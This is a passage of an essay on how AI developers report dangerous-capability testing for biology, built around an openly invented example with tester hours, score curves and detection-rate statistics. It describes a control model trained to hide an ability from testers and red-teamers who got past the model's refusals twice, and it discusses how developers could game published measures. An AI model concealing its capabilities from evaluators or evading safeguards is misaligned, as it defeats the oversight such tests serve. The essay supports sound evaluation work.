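> **All values are invented.** About 400 external testers spent 5,000 hours on the model, and 39 of them spent 40 hours each on biology, or 1,560 hours in total. Thirty of the 39 tested capability in ten separate teams, each with two PhD biologists and a specialist in eliciting language models. The developer wanted each team to match an attacker with a biology degree, 120 hours and $5,000 of computing. Five teams received a helpful-only copy of the release version, and five received a control model that the developer had trained to hide the ability in question. No team knew which model it had. All had literature search, a coding environment and up to 20 attempts per task. Each team tried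 to get a correct solution to a linked series of laboratory-planning problems. None of the five teams with the helpful-only copy succeeded, while four of the five with the control did. The developer did not measure false alarms. On 60 other tasks, which the teams never saw, the helpful-only copy averaged 31% after 10 hours of work per tester, 42% after 20, 46% after 30 and 47% after 40. The remaining nine testers spent 360 hours attacking the release version's safeguards. They got past its refusals twice but never past its monitor. A government institute reviewed the prompts, topics and outputs in confidence. It confirmed this account but thought that the teams should also have fine-tuned the model.

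The new statement considerably changes how thorough the testing appears, without disclosing any pathogen, technique or prompt. Testers spent only 600 of the 5,000 hours, or 12%, looking for dangerous biology capabilities in the new model. Scores had almost stopped rising by the end, so another week of the same work would probably have added little. Fine-tuning might have added more, as the institute's objection suggests.

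Readers can also disagree with the developer's assumptions, which the original sentence did not state. They might think that a determined attacker would spend far more than 120 hours.

### Cost, secrecy, gaming and false precision

Most of this information takes little effort to report. STREAM reports that, in its own sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Developers should already know which version they tested, whether the safeguards were on and how many attempts they allowed. An exception is the breakdown of hours by topic, which requires testers to keep timesheets.

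The control takes the most work. In the invented example it took 600 hours, as many as testing the new model. Kaur's claim that the template requires only data a laboratory already holds seems optimistic for the detection rate. A developer could reduce the work by reusing the rate for later models, as long as the procedure stayed the same and the control remained a fair comparison. Smaller companies could reasonably start with the items that take less work.

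Developers may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a scaffold that elicits a dangerous ability may also be useful for ordinary work. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much as possible and having a third party check the full details. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain why a report leaves out the number of biologists, however.

Any published measure can become a target. A developer could increase its hours by hiring hundreds of inexperienced testers, raise its detection rate by choosing a control whose ability is easy to find, or produce a reassuringly flat score curve by repeating one weak method. But total hours and headcount are easier to inflate than detection rates or score curves. Having an outside body choose the control would help, as would registering the pass mark and the list of methods before testing. Kaur recommends registering such criteria in advance, and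 under STREAM, developers state whether they set their thresholds before or after the test.

STREAM tries to discourage empty compliance by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. It acknowledges that a badly designed test could fully meet the standard, because the standard grades only the reporting. A more detailed form also wouldn't stop a company willing to lie. STREAM cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

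A developer should publish the counts behind a detection rate, because a percentage alone hides how uncertain the rate is. In the invented example, the teams found the control's hidden ability in four of five campaigns, a detection rate of 80%, and found it in none of five campaigns with the new model. If the 80% rate were exact, the campaigns were independent and there were no false alarms, those five failures would divide the odds that the new model has the ability by 3,125. But four successes in five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 34%, and at that rate the same failures would divide the odds by only about 8. Readers can work out this range if the report gives both counts.
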